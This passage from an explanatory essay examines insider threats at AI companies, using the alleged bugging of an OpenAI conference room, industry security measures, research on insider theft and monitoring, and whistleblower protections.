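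Nobody has publicly alleged that Alfozan was paid to place the recorder. The closest thing to a reward in the court papers is a job. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), citing *Wired*, reports that an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family often wrote to him in 2025 and 2026. Prosecutors say the royal was recruiting him for a forthcoming Saudi AI project. In May the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he allegedly replied "100", which prosecutors took as agreement. Ding also expected a job rather than cash. However, recruiting an engineer is legal, and prosecutors have not publicly shown that the offer to Alfozan depended on the recordings.

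In the same filings, prosecutors say that the Saudi government paid for flights for Alfozan's wife and son after his arrest, and that a Saudi military official rebooked them in business class when the first flight was cancelled. His lawyers say that the official is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of her visa. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered in a letter to cover his entire bail. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse said the letter "seems like a blank check", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The offer is weak evidence of espionage, because Saudi consulates have also helped citizens accused of ordinary crimes. In 2016 one put up $100,000 towards bail for a student charged over a fatal car crash in Oregon. The student later disappeared, which explains why prosecutors worried that Alfozan would flee.

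On 19 October Judge Tse kept Alfozan in jail because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court (Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026)). Five weeks later the judge changed his mind and approved a $1 million bond, with Alfozan to pay half and three old friends to guarantee the rest. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said (Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026)).

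Alfozan's lawyers argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. The trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026). By mid-October, neither the FBI nor OpenAI had found evidence that he had leaked anything.

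Senior officials had spoken much more confidently in October. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, presented the case as a counterintelligence matter, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of foreign threats. The charge does not yet support either claim. The defendant may have been motivated by commercial advantage, loyalty to Saudi Arabia or curiosity about his employer's plans, and he could still argue that prosecutors have misread the evidence.

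The case is a useful test of OpenAI's controls even if Alfozan is acquitted, because somebody hid a recorder in that room. Limits on access to weights would not have helped, since the target was conversation. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can see. Such controls might have hidden the executives' calendars from an engineer on another team. But a physical search found the recorder, and investigators then used the cameras and logs to identify a suspect.

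### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

Several former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the discovery did not surprise them. Its November 2026 report, carried by AsiaOne, describes years of complaints that reached senior leaders and the board. Some of the staff who complained came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

Much of the criticism concerned a single large code repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Its size and complexity once gave some protection because a thief would have struggled to find anything, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Staff also worried about research documents on Slack and GitHub.

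OpenAI disputes part of this account. It says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store doesn't contain the weights. A spokesperson said that the company's recent actions showed that its security programme was working. One source told Reuters that in August, before anyone found the recorder, a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. The move suggests that management had accepted at least some of the criticism. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, argued that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense.

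### What developers do now

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI kept some technology on offline computers, blocked outside internet connections unless someone approved them, and used fingerprint scanners at some doors. Its November 2026 account, summarised by Constantin, also describes turnstiles and "tented spaces", areas that only some employees may enter. The company has hired people from the CIA, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's security briefings use past cases of foreign services trying to seduce diplomats. AI developers also tell staff to wipe whiteboards and use privacy screens on public transport.

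Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its staff. More than one employee must approve access to its core datasets. Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

These accounts come from the companies and from anonymous people who know their plans. They describe what the developers have bought and whom they have hired, but no outside auditor has published a test of whether the measures would stop a thief. Turnstiles and closed buildings keep out colleagues with no business there, but they have no effect on the researchers who work inside and know the most valuable methods.

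### When insiders take files

Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme has collected cases of insider crime since the early 2000s. In a 2011 CERT report, Michael Hanley and Joji Montelibano wrote that many insiders who stole information took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. Eric Shaw and Harley Stock put the share at more than half in a review for the security company Symantec the same year. About 65 per cent of the thieves they described had already accepted a new job or started a company, and three-quarters stole material they had permission to open.

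This pattern helps an employer decide where to look. Suppose 750 of a developer's 5,000 staff leave each year, so about 1.25 per cent are in their last month at any time. If half of all thefts happen in that month, an employee in their last month is roughly 80 times as likely to be stealing as any other employee. Reviewing each departure for ten hours would take about four full-time investigators. Almost all the people reviewed would still be honest because thieves are rare, which also limits screening.

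Ding's case shows why a 30-day review is too short. He did most of his copying more than seven months before he resigned, so a review of his last month would have found only the final 66 files. Employers that keep records for a year or two can look back further once someone resigns. But a review that starts at resignation still misses people who have accepted an offer and not announced it, and people who sell secrets and never leave, as Ames did.

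### How well alarms work

Behavioural alarms flag unusual activity, such as a person opening documents that nobody in a similar job reads. Google has run one called Facade since 2018. In a 2024 paper, Alex Kantchelian, Casper Neo and other Google engineers reported that it flagged fewer than one innocent person in 10,000. Among 5,000 employees, that would mean about one false alarm in every two rounds of checks, while the imaginary screening test would flag about 500 people. An alarm can be more accurate than a test of character because it reacts to something a person has done.

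However, the engineers evaluated their own system, and a low false-alarm rate doesn't measure how many thieves it misses. Google was already using Facade when Ding copied the company's files, but there is no public account of whether it flagged him. The files concerned the kind of technology he worked on, so opening them may have looked like normal work.

Other published results are harder to interpret. Few companies release records of real thefts, so many researchers test their detectors on artificial data that Carnegie Mellon created. One version simulates a company with 4,000 employees and five malicious insiders. A program that finds all five may have learned how the simulation represents a thief, and real thieves could behave differently.

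### Who notices

People expose more insiders than software does, at least in ordinary fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2024*, by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found that 43 per cent of cases were detected by a tip, and that more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audits uncovered 14 per cent of cases, reviews by managers 13 per cent, automated monitoring about 5 per cent and external audits 3 per cent.

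An early CERT study, published by Marisa Randazzo and colleagues with the US Secret Service in 2004, covered 23 insider incidents at banks and other financial companies. People outside the security team, many of them customers, detected 61 per cent of the incidents. After detection, system logs helped to identify the insider in 74 per cent of cases. In 85 per cent, someone else had known at least part of what the insider was planning or doing, though some of those people were accomplices.

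People outside the workplace exposed most of the spies and thieves described earlier, including Walker, Toebbe and Ding. The main exceptions are OpenAI's sweep and Google's detection of Samaneh Ghandali's alleged copying.

The comparison somewhat understates the effect of technical controls. An employee who gives up because a download needs approval never becomes a case, so the comparison misses the thefts that controls prevent. Fraud victims may also notice that money is missing, whereas a company still has its weights after someone copies them. An AI developer may therefore need logs more than a bank does, even though a colleague may still be the first to suspect something.

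### What the controls cost

If approvals and locked systems take 15 minutes a day from each of 5,000 employees, the company loses 1,250 hours a day, the work of about 156 people. The greater loss may be the ideas employees would have had if they could share their work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each scientist to know only what the job required. Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to allow a weekly seminar at Los Alamos where scientists discussed the whole project, because they needed each other's ideas. Klaus Fuchs worked there and betrayed much of what he learned, but as a theorist on the plutonium bomb he would have known a great deal under the stricter rule too.

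Monitoring can also make honest people behave worse. In *Stripped of Agency* (2021), Chase Thiel, Julena Bonner and colleagues found that monitored American employees reported more rule-breaking, including theft of office equipment. In an experiment, people who knew they were being watched were more likely to cheat, apparently because they felt less responsible for what they did.

Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters. They reported in *Cleaning House* (2015) that theft fell by about 22 per cent while revenue rose, and they think waiters who could no longer steal put more effort into selling. The software looked for specific tricks with bills. Narrow monitoring of something staff already accept as theft may avoid much of the resentment that general surveillance causes.

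Under the condition for selling, the two effects can cancel out. For the engineer with $4 million to lose, monitoring that raises the chance of getting caught from 20 to 25 per cent adds $200,000 to the expected loss. But if the monitoring also makes the engineer feel that the company deserves no loyalty, the $200,000 personal cost of betrayal could fall to zero, leaving the lowest tempting offer unchanged.

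Monitoring poses a more serious problem for whistleblowers, whose copying can look the same as a thief's. The five people who described OpenAI's security weaknesses to Reuters spoke anonymously. A system that finds employees who send documents to foreign buyers would also find those who send them to reporters, and management might want to use it for both.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in 2024 illustrates how enforcing limits on sharing information can discourage employees from raising security concerns. He had sent the board a memo criticising the company's protection against foreign spies. He says OpenAI later dismissed him partly because of the memo and partly for sharing a document with outside researchers after removing sensitive material from it. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but colleagues who believe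 him have a reason to keep their own warnings to themselves.

### Safe ways to report, help and leave

American law gives people who report wrongdoing some protection. Since 2016, someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected crime, can't be held liable under trade secret law. This doesn't cover giving the secret to a journalist. A California law in force since January 2026 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who work on the most serious safety risks for reporting those risks, and requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law covers few employees, and it may not protect someone who reports a poorly secured training recipe, since that may not count as a catastrophic danger.

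A developer can go further by sending employees' reports to someone outside the management chain, such as a board committee. It can also require that committee's approval before investigators search for the source of a leak to the press. Investigators could still use their tools to find people who sell secrets, but would have to justify using them against a critic. The same channel would help detect theft, because colleagues are often the first to notice it. An employee who has been approached by a suspicious recruiter, or fears that a friend has, needs to know that reporting it won't unfairly end anyone's career.

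Some employees need help more than surveillance, and an emergency loan or confidential debt advice costs little compared with the theft of a model. Andrew Moore and colleagues at CERT argued in 2016 that employers rely too much on threats, and that staff who feel supported are less likely to cause harm. Their evidence came largely from a small survey of organisations, so the claim is plausible but unproven. The help also has to be separate from the security team, or the people in most trouble will avoid it.

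How a company delivers bad news also affects whether employees steal. In a 1990 study, the psychologist Jerald Greenberg compared factories owned by one company, two of which temporarily cut pay by 15 per cent. Theft rose in both, but much less in the one where a manager explained the cut at length and expressed regret. Those workers stole tools and supplies, which is very different from an AI researcher deciding to take a training method. Still, explaining a decision takes little time or money, and the case of Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA abruptly dismissed, shows the harm a resentful former employee can do with what he remembers.

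Departure terms can cause resentment, as OpenAI found in May 2024. The company had threatened former staff with the loss of vested shares if they refused to sign its exit agreements or criticised it. After the terms became public, Sam Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped them. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some staff in Britain for up to a year while barring them from working for a competitor, which gives the secret methods they know time to lose value. A frustrated researcher may dislike waiting a year, and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a rival.

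Employers can review every departing employee's recent file copying and tell staff about the review when they are hired. People who leave on good terms then have no reason to take it as an accusation, and anyone thinking of copying files knows the company will check.
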